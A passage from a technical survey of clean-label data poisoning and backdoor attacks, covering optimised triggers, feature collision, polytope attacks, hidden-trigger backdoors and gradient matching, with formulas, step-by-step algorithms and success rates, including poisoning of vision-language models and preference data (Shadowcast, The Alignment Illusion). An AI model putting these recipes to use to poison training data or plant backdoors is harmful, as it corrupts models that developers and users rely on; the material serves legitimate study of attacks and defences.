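| Random values | 0.6% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.2% |
| Colour pattern optimised on CIFAR-10's measured covariance | 10.2% |
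| Checkerboard of 2×2-pixel blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0% |
| Grey pattern optimised on CIFAR-10's measured covariance | 93.5% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The checkerboard performs best, but the table also shows that the Fisher ratio is an unreliable guide. Allowing colour can only raise the maximum ratio, yet the optimised colour pattern did far worse than the grey one. Horizontal and vertical stripes score the same in theory but differ by 26 points in practice. The theory leaves out something about how networks learn that favours certain patterns.

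The attack reached its 95.7% success rate with 20 poisoned airplanes and no magnification, and it averaged 93% across all ten CIFAR-10 target classes. With a single poisoned airplane, the success rate was 74%. An unpoisoned model assigned at most 5.2% of triggered images to the target class, so the pattern isn't adversarial noise. Making the poisons took less than a tenth of a second, compared with a quarter of an hour to more than a day for most of the optimised attacks.

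On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a bound of 16/255, the success rate was 83.8% with 520 poisoned images. This is only 0.4% of the training set, but 40% of the 1,300 images in the target class. With 460 poisoned images, the rate fell to 59%. Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack, with success rates of 36% and 50% using 20 poisons. Because the pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, a strong blur erases it. Using 2×2 blocks and 100 poisons brought the success rate on blurred CIFAR-10 images back up to between 51% and 71%.

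When the same researchers ran the other attacks with 20 poisons at 10/255, COMBAT reached 6% and Narcissus 0.5%. The Narcissus figure is hard to reconcile with the 31% that Zeng and colleagues report for 25 poisons at a bound of only 2/255, even allowing for their different target class and their tripling of the trigger at test time.

### What a generalisation bound can guarantee

All of these attacks need the trigger to work on classes it never appeared with in training. For example, the trigger might appear only on training images of birds, labelled "bird", but the attacker needs it to work on trucks. Yu and colleagues looked for conditions that guarantee this, and proved two upper bounds on the victim's errors.

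Their bound on clean images holds for any trigger. Let N be the number of training examples, α the poisoned fraction of the target class, m the number of classes, and W and D the width and depth of the network. Then, with high probability,

clean test error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (error on the poisoned training set) + O(√(mW²D²/(N(1 − α)²)))

plus a smaller term that also shrinks as N grows. So a network that fits the poisoned data well will also classify clean images well, given enough data for its size. With α = 0.1, the factor in front of the training error is about 4.2. But the amount of data required is enormous. For ten classes, 50,000 images and a network 18 layers deep and 512 units wide, the expression inside the O(·) comes to about 145, while an error rate can never exceed 1. Unless the constant hidden in the O(·) is tiny, the bound guarantees nothing for a network of that size.

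The bound on triggered images needs assumptions about the trigger. Write P(x) for the pattern added to image x, f for the victim model, h for a model trained on clean data, and fₜ and hₜ for the probabilities they give to the target class. Yu and colleagues assume that:

- **The trigger hides the true class.** On target-class images, the average of hₜ(x + P(x)) is at most κ, so the clean model no longer recognises a triggered bird.
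- **Triggers look alike across classes.** Any kind of pattern is at most λ times as likely to occur on images from other classes as on target-class images. If every image gets the same pattern, λ = 1.
- **The backdoor responds to the trigger alone.** The difference fₜ − hₜ, which is what poisoning added to the model, changes by at most τ on average when the input is the bare pattern P(x) instead of x + P(x).

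Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ − O(1/N),

Pr[ f(x + P(x)) ≠ t ] ≤ λ · O( (R + C)/α + √(ln(1/ρ)/(Nα)) + κ + τ + (λ − 1)/λ )

where R is the victim's average loss on the poisoned training set and C measures how flexible networks of that size are. The division by α is there because a low average loss says little about a handful of poisons.

The proof starts with triggered birds and then extends to triggered trucks. The victim model has learned to label triggered birds "bird", which the clean model would not do, so poisoning must have added a strong response to them. By the last assumption, the pattern alone also produces that response. Patterns made for trucks resemble those made for birds, so they produce it too, and by the same assumption they still do when placed on a truck.

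Yu and colleagues built an attack to fit these conditions. It adds adversarial noise to most of the image to hide the true class. In the upper-left corner it adds a "shortcut", a pattern so regular that even a very simple model can detect it. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the combination succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 22% for adversarial noise alone and 30% for the shortcut alone. This is good evidence that meeting the conditions is one way to build a strong trigger.

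These conditions are sufficient for an attack to work, but not necessary. Narcissus makes a model more confident that a bird is a bird, so κ is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous, and COMBAT explicitly trains its trigger to leave the clean model's answer unchanged, yet both attacks work. An attacker also can't check the condition on the backdoor's response beforehand, because it involves the trained victim model.

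### Choosing which images to poison

The attacks above pick their poisons at random from the target class. Nguyen and colleagues instead poisoned the unusual images in that class, which serves the same purpose as hiding the true class and requires no extra change to the pixels. They got the idea from mislabelled poisons, which share few features with the target class.

Like Narcissus, their method suits someone who supplies a single class, such as a collector who provides all the pictures of a plant that grows in only one region. Measuring difficulty directly would require training a model on every class, so they use a nearest-neighbour score instead. The score is a rough substitute. It has a correlation of 0.50 with a standard measure of difficulty on CIFAR-10 airplanes, but it still makes a large difference.

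The size of the gain depends on the trigger. With 250 poisoned airplanes, the small patch's success rate rose by 55 points. The rate for Barni and colleagues' sine wave rose from 50% to 76%, and the rate for a pattern blended over the whole picture rose from 29% to 45%. An attacker with some unrelated photographs can instead train a classifier to tell airplanes from everything else and poison the airplanes with the highest loss. This takes more effort but worked almost as well, with success rates three to four points lower for the patch and the sine wave. Selecting images barely reduced clean accuracy.

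### Triggers in generated training images

Developers with little data sometimes use an image generator to make variations of their pictures. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, from February 2026, found that existing triggers work worse on such images. Averaged over six small datasets, COMBAT's success rate fell from 23% to 8%. The paper attributes this to the κ term in Yu and colleagues' bound, since clean models remain more confident about generated images that carry a trigger. This confidence rose from 0.33 to 0.45 on one dataset, but only from 0.29 to 0.30 on a dataset of pets, where COMBAT's success rate still fell from 18% to 4%. The explanation is a conjecture, because a looser upper bound doesn't show that the error itself is higher.

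The paper's own attack, InvLBA, puts the trigger inside the generator, Stable Diffusion. The generator turns a picture into a compressed representation z, adds noise, and then removes the noise in steps to produce a new picture. Partway through, InvLBA replaces z with (1 + w)·z + b. It learns w and b beforehand by adjusting them until a surrogate classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. The remaining steps then blend the change into the image. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the average success rate was 72%, ranging from 40% on a set of 196 car models to 98% on a reduced CIFAR-10. InvLBA's objective lacks a term like the one that stops COMBAT from producing adversarial noise, so some of this success might not depend on the poisoning.

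The paper also tested whether people could spot the poisoned images. Twenty participants, briefed on what triggers tend to look like, tried to pick the one in each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from random guessing.

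## Feature collision: images that look like one class and are represented as another

The optimised triggers of the previous attacks all appear in the training images. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues found a way to do targeted poisoning without a trigger, which they named feature collision. They altered a picture of a frog so that it still looks like a frog to a person, but its features in the network are almost the same as those of one particular airplane. Training on the picture with its correct label, "frog", then teaches the model to label that airplane "frog" as well.

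In the paper's terms, the airplane is the "target instance" and frogs are the "base class". These correspond to the chosen input and the target class, since the attacker wants the model to predict "frog".

### The objective and its two steps

Write φ(x) for the features of a picture x, c for the chosen input and b for an ordinary picture from the target class. The poison is

p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(c)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²

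The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the chosen input in feature space. Reducing it makes the network represent the frog the way it represents the airplane. The second term is the squared distance between the poison and the original frog in pixel space, which keeps the picture looking like a frog. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. If β is too large, the poison's features stay too far from the airplane's, and if it is too small, the frog becomes visibly distorted.

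The algorithm starts from b and alternates between two updates:

1. **Forward step:** x̂ = x − λ·∇ₓ‖φ(x) − φ(c)‖². This is gradient descent on the pixels, with step size λ, and it moves the picture's features towards those of the airplane.
2. **Backward step:** x = (x̂ + λβ·b)/(1 + λβ). This is a weighted average of the new picture and the original frog. If λβ is 0.01, every pixel value moves about 1% of the way back to where it started.

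An attacker can also drop the second term and clip the image to a fixed perturbation bound after each forward step. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues got the same success rate with a bound of only 2/255.

### Why a faint change can move a feature so far

Suppose that a feature is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount. A single change adds only about 0.0003 to the feature, but all the changes push in the same direction:

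3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the feature by less than 0.02. If pixel values also vary independently from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.25, then the feature's standard deviation is about 0.14. The attacker's shift of 0.96 is therefore nearly seven standard deviations. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent and real networks are not linear, but tiny changes still add up in the same way.

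A collision has to match all the features at once, which is harder than changing just one, but the attacker has many more pixel values to adjust than features to match. Shafahi and colleagues used a small CIFAR-10 network with fewer than 200 features in its second-to-last layer. They found that the algorithm needed fewer iterations when the original image had a higher resolution.

### One poison against a frozen network

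Collisions work best when the victim freezes the feature layers. Shafahi and colleagues froze all of InceptionV3 except the last layer, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 pictures of each. They ran this experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different test picture as the chosen input and a single poison made for it. The model misclassified the chosen input in every trial, with a median confidence of 99.6%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so a routine check would not have raised suspicion.

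Retraining can move the boundary but can't change the features. Before retraining, a poison that looks like a dog but has the features of a fish lies on the fish side of the boundary. To fit the poison's label, retraining has to turn the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, which explains the average rotation of 23 degrees. If the poison ends up at a distance m from the new boundary, every point within m of the poison is also on the dog side. That includes the chosen fish if its features are close enough to the poison's.

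The perfect score depends partly on the small training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any set of labels as long as no two pictures had identical features. With far more examples than weights, the layer might not be able to fit every poison image's label. Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker shouldn't generally expect 100% success. The attack still succeeded on all 100 chosen inputs when they added cats as a third class, but that class also added 2,048 weights.

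### Why retraining every layer undoes the collision

Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a small CIFAR-10 network in which every layer was trainable. They altered an image of a frog so that its features overlapped with those of an airplane image, then continued training from the original parameters. After this training, the frog was back among the other frogs in feature space, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the decision boundary had barely moved.

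The collision exploits a flaw in the early layers, which respond strongly to a faint pattern that a person would ignore. The poison is labeled "frog" but has the features of an airplane, so its loss is high, and the gradient now reaches those early layers. They learn to respond less to the pattern, and the picture's features become those of a frog again. The poison is in effect a correctly labeled adversarial example, so the victim's training works like adversarial training and repairs the flaw that the attacker needs.

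To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues put some of the airplane into the poison. They replaced the original picture b with

γ·c + (1 − γ)·b

where γ is the opacity of the overlay, usually 30%, and then ran the collision algorithm as before. The network can learn to ignore an artificial pattern, but it needs the airplane's real features to recognise airplanes. They also used about 50 poisons made from different pictures, so that the network would have to find features that separate all of them from the chosen input. Under these conditions, the chosen input's features moved with the poisons across the almost unchanged boundary into the target class.

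With 50 poisons, the attack made the model label a chosen bird "dog" in about 60% of 30 trials. Attacks that used frogs against airplanes succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the model had classified correctly with the least confidence. In a test on one airplane, leaving out the overlay, the collision step or the variety of original pictures made the attack fail.

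These results stretch the idea of a clean label. An overlay at 30% opacity can change a pixel value by up to 76 out of 255, many times the usual limit. Shafahi and colleagues say the overlay is often hard to recognise in such small pictures, but concede that the frog images made to target airplanes do not always look clean. The victim network also started from the attacker's parameters and trained for only ten epochs at a very low learning rate, which made it much easier to attack than a network trained from scratch.

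### Surrounding the chosen input

Collisions are also less reliable when the attacker does not know the victim's feature layers. Two equally accurate networks can represent the same image differently, so a poison that collides with the chosen input in one may be far from it in another. An attacker could look for a poison that collides in many surrogate networks at once, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that this makes the chosen input visible in the poison. In one of their examples, the outline of a fish appeared in pictures of hooks.

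An alternative is to surround the chosen input with several poisons. In a two-dimensional feature space, for example, the poisons might be at (0, 4) and (0, −4) and the chosen input at (0, 0). Any straight boundary that puts both poisons on one side must put the chosen input there too. A single poison at (1, 0) would be four times closer to the input, but a boundary could still separate the two.

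Zhu and colleagues prove the general rule. Every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons p₁, …, pₖ to the target class also assigns c to it if, and only if,

φ(c) = a₁·φ(p₁) + … + aₖ·φ(pₖ), where every aⱼ ≥ 0 and a₁ + … + aₖ = 1

The chosen input c lies inside the convex polytope whose corners are the poisons, so a linear classifier's scores for c are weighted averages of its scores for the poisons. A class that scores highest on every poison therefore also scores highest on c. If c were outside the polytope, a flat boundary could separate it from all the poisons, so at least one linear classifier would label c differently from them.

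To make the poisons, the attacker minimises

½ · Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(c) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(c)‖²

over both the pictures pⱼ and the weights aᵢⱼ, with each picture inside a perturbation bound. The outer sum runs over the surrogates. Each surrogate has its own weights, so the chosen input can be in a different part of the polytope in each of them. The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for the current pictures and taking one gradient step on the pictures. Zhu and colleagues also switched off random units in the surrogates at each step (a technique called dropout), which gave them many slightly different networks at little cost.

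In the main test, the victim retrained only the last layer of its model on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, including five poisoned ships (1% of the pictures and 10% of the ships). The attacker wanted the model to label a particular frog "ship". Zhu and colleagues optimised the poisons on 18 surrogate models and attacked eight network architectures, six of which the surrogates also used. Ordinary collisions, optimised on the same surrogates, never succeeded more than 50% of the time on any of the eight. The polytope attack came close to or exceeded 50% on most of them.

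The theorem does not guarantee success on a network the attacker hasn't seen. Five points span at most four dimensions, and these feature spaces have hundreds, so the chosen input will almost never lie exactly inside the polytope in such a network. But the input only has to be close to the polytope, and the region close to a whole polytope is larger than the region close to its corners.

Retraining every layer defeats this version too, with success rates near zero on most victims. The rate was zero even on ResNet50, one of the surrogate architectures. Zhu and colleagues then built polytopes in several layers at once, which raised the rate above 60% on the architectures they had used as surrogates. GoogLeNet, which they had left out of the surrogates for this test, remained very hard to attack.

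The original search also does little to move the chosen input further in once it has reached the edge of the polytope. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed all the weights at 1/k, so that the average of the poisons coincides with the chosen input. Reported success rates were 7.44% higher on average when the victim retrained the last layer and 26.75% higher when it retrained every layer. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the computation, which had taken about 15 of the 17 GPU-hours needed to make five poisons.

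An attacker can also aim the poisons at several photographs of the same object. When the victim retrained only the last layer of the model, this attack succeeded on about half of the new photographs of that object, so the attacker no longer had to know the exact test image. Researchers still use both methods to test defences, as in *SAGE* (2026).

### Collisions in vision-language models

Newer systems again use the frozen layers that make collisions easy. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Developers commonly adapt such a model by freezing its vision encoder, an often public component that turns the picture into features, and training the parts that turn those features into words.

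Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, used feature collision to make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They altered photographs of Biden, within a bound of 8/255, until the encoder gave them nearly the same features as photographs of Trump. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, captioned each photograph, and a language model rewrote the caption to mention Biden by name. To a person checking the pair, the photograph and caption both show Biden, but the model learns to associate Trump's features with text about Biden.

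They added the poisons to 3,500 clean pairs and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 itself on the mixture. With 30 poisons, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, the model identified Trump as Biden in over 95% of new photographs, and it mistook a "check engine" light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. This attack is broader than the original collision because it affects a whole category of unaltered pictures instead of a single picture. The poisons came from many different pairs of photographs, which probably helps the effect generalise.

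Shadowcast can also change how a model describes a subject. Xu and colleagues altered pictures of healthy meals to have the features of junk food and paired them with captions about nutrition, and the model then described hamburgers and fries as healthy. They also made it describe video games as good for children's physical health, but the clean model had already done so for about half the test pictures. Poisons made on other vision-language models were weaker but usually still worked. Compressing the training images as JPEGs left the attack effective in three of the four tasks.

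Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, applied feature collision to image generators that learn from human preferences. To train these generators, people choose the better of two pictures for a prompt, and a reward model, usually built on a frozen encoder, learns to predict their choices. The attacker submits a good picture of a CEO with hair, altered so that the encoder represents it as a bald CEO, alongside a worse picture. Annotators honestly choose the better one, and the reward model learns to favour baldness whenever the prompt mentions a CEO.

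With 2% of the preference pairs poisoned and a bound of 8/255, the share of CEOs that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew as bald rose from 9% to 65%. It reached 92% with a training method that learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. In a small study of 120 poisoned pairs, annotators chose the altered picture 91.7% of the time and flagged 0.8% of the pairs as suspicious. The attack failed to make the same generator draw cats in an anime style, with success rates of 2% and 16%. Duan and colleagues suggest that the generator almost never drew such cats to begin with, so the reward model had little to reinforce.

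Two papers from 2026 report attacks that are stronger than simple collisions. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues) poisoned 5% of the training data. It used an image generator to redraw part of each poisoned picture so that the picture's features approached those of one carrying a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on four vision-language models, compared with 56% to 66% for Shadowcast. But CBV does not limit how much pixels can change inside the redrawn region, so larger changes may explain some of the difference. *CBV* also classifies Shadowcast as dirty-label because Shadowcast rewrites captions, although those captions correctly describe the pictures.

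Jian and Yang (2026) found a much wider gap in *DPOison-VL*, where they poisoned the preference training of a small vision-language model. Feature collisions succeeded 12.5%, 1.8% and 2.2% of the time on three tasks, while their own method, which matches gradients instead of features, reached 79.8%, 66.5% and 98.0%. They suggest that whole responses carry finer distinctions than class labels. Preference training alone can't explain the gap, since Duan and colleagues made collisions work in preference training too, though with image generators.

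*DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies feature collision to speech recordings. It makes the poisons collide with recordings that carry a trigger, which turns targeted poisoning into a backdoor.

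## Hidden triggers in fine-tuned models

An ordinary feature-collision attack makes a model misclassify one chosen picture. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, extended this attack into a backdoor. Each of their poisons looks like the target class, but its features match those of a source-class picture with a trigger pasted on it. The attacker withholds the triggered pictures, so the victim fine-tunes a public pre-trained model on poisons that have correct labels and no trigger. The attacker can then paste the trigger on new source-class pictures, and the model assigns many of them to the target class.

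### The constrained objective

Suppose that the source class is "mountain bike" and the target class is "iPod", one of the pairs in the paper. Let s be a picture of a bike, q the trigger pattern, and m a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The triggered picture is

s̃ = s ⊙ (1 − m) + q ⊙ m

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the trigger replaces whatever was under it. With b an ordinary picture of an iPod and φ the features, the poison is

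p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(s̃)‖² subject to ‖x − b‖∞ ≤ ε

The original collision attack penalised changes to the pixels, while this one sets a hard limit on those changes, usually 16/255, and searches using projected gradient descent. In most experiments, φ was the second-to-last layer of AlexNet, an older image network.

The trigger can be an opaque, colourful patch, because people inspecting the training data won't see it. Saha and colleagues made theirs by smoothly enlarging a random four-by-four grid of colours. They argue that at test time, being easy to apply matters more for a trigger than being inconspicuous.

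### From one picture to a whole class

A poison made for a single triggered picture would probably work only for that picture, with the trigger in that position. To cover the whole source class, the attacker makes K poisons together:

1. Pick K random target-class pictures as the starting points of the poisons.
2. Pick K random source-class pictures and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
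3. Pair every poison with a different triggered picture, preferring pictures that are close to it in feature space.
4. Take one gradient step on the poisons to reduce the total squared feature distance within the pairs, then clip each poison to its perturbation bound.
5. Return to step 2 with new source pictures and new positions.

The one-to-one pairing in step 3 keeps the poisons spread out. If each poison moved towards the nearest triggered picture, many could end up near the same few pictures and leave the rest of the class uncovered. The algorithm goes through the poisons in turn and gives each the nearest triggered picture that is still unpaired. An exact method would find a better overall pairing but take longer. Making 100 poisons in 5,000 rounds took about five minutes on one graphics card.

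### Why a trigger can work without appearing in the training data

The victim's final layer is trained on features and labels, not pixels. If a poison's features equal those of a triggered bike, then training the final layer on the poison, labelled "iPod", has the same effect as training it on the triggered bike with the wrong label "iPod". The frozen layers already respond to the trigger, as they would to any coloured patch, and the final layer learns to associate that response with "iPod".

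Take a network with only two features. The first, u, is −1 for bikes and +1 for iPods. The second, v, is 2 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The final layer computes the score

4u + w·v

and predicts "iPod" if it is positive. On clean data v is always 0, so w has no effect on the loss and can stay at 0. A triggered bike then scores −4, and the model correctly labels it a bike. Now add poisons with u = −1 and v = 2, labelled "iPod", and suppose that training raises w until they score 2. This requires w = 3. Every triggered bike now scores 2 as well, while the scores of clean pictures haven't changed at all.

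An incomplete collision is much less effective. If the poisons only reach u = 0 and v = 1.5, training can stop at w = 1.33, and a triggered bike still scores −1.33. The poisons have to lose the features of an iPod as well as gain those of the trigger. Hard-to-classify images make better clean-label poisons for the same reason.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate the effect for a linear classifier and two classes with normally distributed inputs. Their poisons are mislabelled triggered examples, which a perfect collision would imitate. Let π be the poisoned share of the source class, A the shift that the trigger causes and S half the distance between the two class averages, with both distances measured in standard deviations of the variation within a class. If the trigger's shift is unrelated to the difference between the classes, then for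 small π and large A the success rate approaches

Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2) ), with e = πA²

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For S = 2, the clean accuracy is 97.7%, and the success rate is 31% at e = 1, 60% at e = 2 and 84% at e = 4. Since the formula squares A, doubling the trigger's shift helps the attacker as much as using four times as many poisons. The loss of clean accuracy is only of order π², so a small dose of poison barely affects it.

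### Results with two classes

In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues drew ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they made poisons from 200 pictures per class and kept the 100 with the closest feature matches. They added these to 800 other target-class pictures and trained a new final layer on a frozen AlexNet to separate the two classes. The trigger was 30 by 30 pixels, less than 2% of the area of a 224 by 224 picture. They pasted it at ten random positions on each of 100 new source-class pictures.

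An unpoisoned model classified 98.7% of the triggered pictures correctly. The poisoned model classified 43.7% correctly, so with only two classes, the attack success rate was 56.3%. On clean pictures, the poisoned model's accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% for the unpoisoned model. The results varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A plot of the features for one pair showed that the boundary had shifted, putting some but not all of the triggered pictures on the target side.

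The similarity of the two classes made little difference. Accuracy on triggered pictures fell to 42.8% for ten hand-picked pairs, such as school bus and bullet train, and to 41.9% for pairs of dog breeds. On CIFAR-10 it fell further, from 99.3% to 18.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 100% to 97.1%. But the CIFAR-10 attack used 800 poisons alongside 1,500 clean pictures per class, and it always kept the trigger in the same corner, where it covered 6% of the picture.

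Saha and colleagues also compared their poisons with dirty-label ones made from source-class images. The table gives the success rates on the ten ImageNet pairs.

| Poisons added to 800 target-class pictures | Hidden trigger, correct labels | Visible trigger, wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The differences are far smaller than the variation between pairs. The explanation above predicts this, since a good collision gives the final layer nearly the same input as the triggered picture it imitates. The comparison also makes the hidden trigger look better, because freezing the network weakens the dirty-label attack too. With 400 poisons, a third of the target class carried the wrong label, yet the dirty-label attack still failed more than a fifth of the time. At that number of poisons, the hidden-trigger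 model's clean accuracy had fallen to 96.1%.

Trigger size mattered more than the perturbation bound. Raising the bound from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the success rate only from 54% to 58%. Shrinking the trigger to 15 by 15 pixels cut the rate to 37%, and enlarging it to 60 by 60 raised it to 88%, although a patch that large may also hide part of the object. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created the CIFAR-10 attack in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and also found that larger triggers worked better, with success rates of 69% for an eight-by-eight trigger, 33% for five by five and 20% for three by three.

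### More classes and newer networks

With only two classes, any error on a triggered picture counts as a success, so Saha and colleagues also trained a final layer on 20 ImageNet classes, with 400 poisons in the target class and about 1,100 ordinary training pictures in each class. When the poisons imitated triggered pictures from a single source class, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time on that class. When the attacker wanted the trigger to work on all 19 other classes, the rate was 30.7%, against 5% for random guessing. A few hundred poisons cannot cover triggered pictures from many classes, because those pictures are spread widely through feature space.

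They then attacked a model with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again from a single source class. The success rate was 36% with 400 poisons and 63% with 1,000. In a follow-up, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), Subramanya, Saha and colleagues used 600 poisons, or 0.05% of the training set, to attack six newer networks with frozen features. The success rates on three convolutional networks ranged from 35% for ResNet-50 to 55% for VGG16. On three vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, they were 38%, 61% and 84%. The most accurate of the six networks, a transformer called CaiT, was also the easiest to attack. No unpoisoned model assigned any triggered picture to the target class, so the patch alone doesn't explain these results. The dirty-label attack did better here, with a success rate of 70% against 61% for the hidden-trigger attack on ViT-Base,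 the only network for which Subramanya and colleagues report both.

They also mapped which parts of a triggered picture contributed most to the prediction. On the transformers, the maps clearly highlighted the trigger, although no training picture had contained it. This fits the idea that the frozen layers represent the patch like any other content and that retraining only changes which class it counts towards. On the convolutional networks, the maps mostly missed the trigger even where the attack had worked, so these maps cannot rule out a hidden trigger.

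### Dependence on a known, frozen network

All of these attacks used the victim's own pre-trained model to make the poisons, and the victim left most of that model unchanged. Saha and colleagues relaxed the second condition slightly by matching features at AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which comes before its three fully connected layers. The attack succeeded 50% of the time when the victim retrained only the final layer and 35% when the victim retrained all three from scratch. The convolutional layers stayed frozen, so the poisons' features there remained close to those of triggered pictures, but the retrained layers probably had more ways to tell the two apart.

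If the victim also retrains the layers that produce the matched features, those features may no longer match, and Souri and colleagues report that the attack is ineffective on networks trained from scratch. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis of mislabelled poisons, by contrast, learning features helps the attacker. An attacker who can use only a hundredth as many poisons needs a trigger ten times as strong if the features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger. The model can learn such a feature because these poisons contain the trigger, whereas a hidden-trigger poison contains only a faint pattern that imitates the trigger in one particular network.

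Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much the attacker needs to know about that network. In each row of the table, the victim retrained only the final layer on CIFAR-10.

| Network used to make the poisons | Victim's network | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | 69% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | 18% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | The same | 25% |
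| AlexNet, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2% |

Poisons made on the wrong network almost never worked. Using the right network did not guarantee success either, as the ResNet-18 rows show. Even on AlexNet, the success rate fell to 11% when pre-training included the usual random crops and flips. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the 25% success rate as evidence that the attack is weaker when the pre-training and fine-tuning data are separate, as they usually are in practice. But they had also switched from AlexNet to ResNet-18, where the attack worked slightly less often when the data overlapped, so the change of network could explain the whole drop.

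Very small training sets also hinder hidden-trigger attacks. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on five pictures from each of five classes. The original hidden-trigger attack had a success rate of 26.8%, compared with 19.2% for an unpoisoned model. They raised the rate to 89.1% with a trigger optimised to move a picture's features as far as possible from their normal position. They also altered all 25 training pictures, within a bound of 8/255, to pull the target class towards the features of triggered pictures and push the other classes away. An attacker would rarely control a victim's entire training set, and this version still requires the victim's pre-trained model.

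Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Megatron*, drop that requirement for vision transformers and make the poisons on a surrogate model. They first optimise the trigger so that source-class pictures carrying it produce nearly the same output in the surrogate's last attention layer as target-class pictures, and then make the poisons by matching features within a perturbation bound. They report success rates of up to 96%, and high rates even when the surrogate and the victim have different transformer designs. Like the other optimised triggers, this one needs to be tested on an unpoisoned model as a control.

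## Gradient matching: poisons that train the model like a mislabelled example

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker has no fixed features to match and has to work out how the poisons will affect all of training. Researchers first managed this for targeted poisoning.

### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

Let c be the chosen input, such as a photograph of an otter, and t the target class, such as "Labrador retriever". Write L(x, y, θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on a picture x with label y. The training set has N labelled pictures (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the attacker may add a change Δᵢ to P of them. The attacker wants to

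minimise L(c, t, θ*(Δ)) over Δ, where θ*(Δ) = argmin over θ of (1/N) · Σ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Every Δᵢ has to stay inside the perturbation bound, and it is zero for the pictures the attacker cannot touch.

The part after "where" is the inner problem, the victim's ordinary training, in which the victim looks for parameters that fit all the pictures, poisons included, to their correct labels. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the changes Δ that make the resulting model most confident that the otter is a Labrador, so L(c, t, θ) is the attacker's loss. The problem is bilevel because the attacker has to solve the victim's problem to tell how good a choice of Δ is.

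To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs the derivative of this loss with respect to the pixels. But the pixels affect the loss only through training, which is a long chain of steps:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α·∇L_train(θₖ, Δ)

The chain rule then requires differentiating back through every training step. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of steps at about 100,000 in its setting and calls the exact problem intractable for deep networks. Numerical errors also grow with each step. The attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters or batch order, so poisons that work perfectly in one simulated training run may fail in the real one.

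Memory is less of an obstacle than it was. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that the direct method would need terabytes of storage even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, which works on models with billions of parameters, saves only a few states of the model and reruns parts of training to recover the others. Computing one exact gradient over T training steps takes 1 + logₖ(T) training runs and about k·logₖ(T) stored states, where the user picks k. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is five runs and about 40 states.

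These exact gradients were often infinite or useless when Engstrom and colleagues computed them for standard training procedures. They had to make training smoother, for example by widening the network and scaling down its outputs. They then altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which cut the model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same poisons cut the accuracy of a model with standard training from 92.8% to 82.6%. This attack had no perturbation bound and could change labels as well as pixels, so it does not show what exact gradients would achieve in a clean-label attack.

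### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, the attack of Huang and colleagues, replaces the whole of training with a short stretch of it. Starting from some parameters θ₀, the attacker simulates two training steps on data that includes the poisons:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α·∇L_train(θ₀, Δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α·∇L_train(θ₁, Δ)

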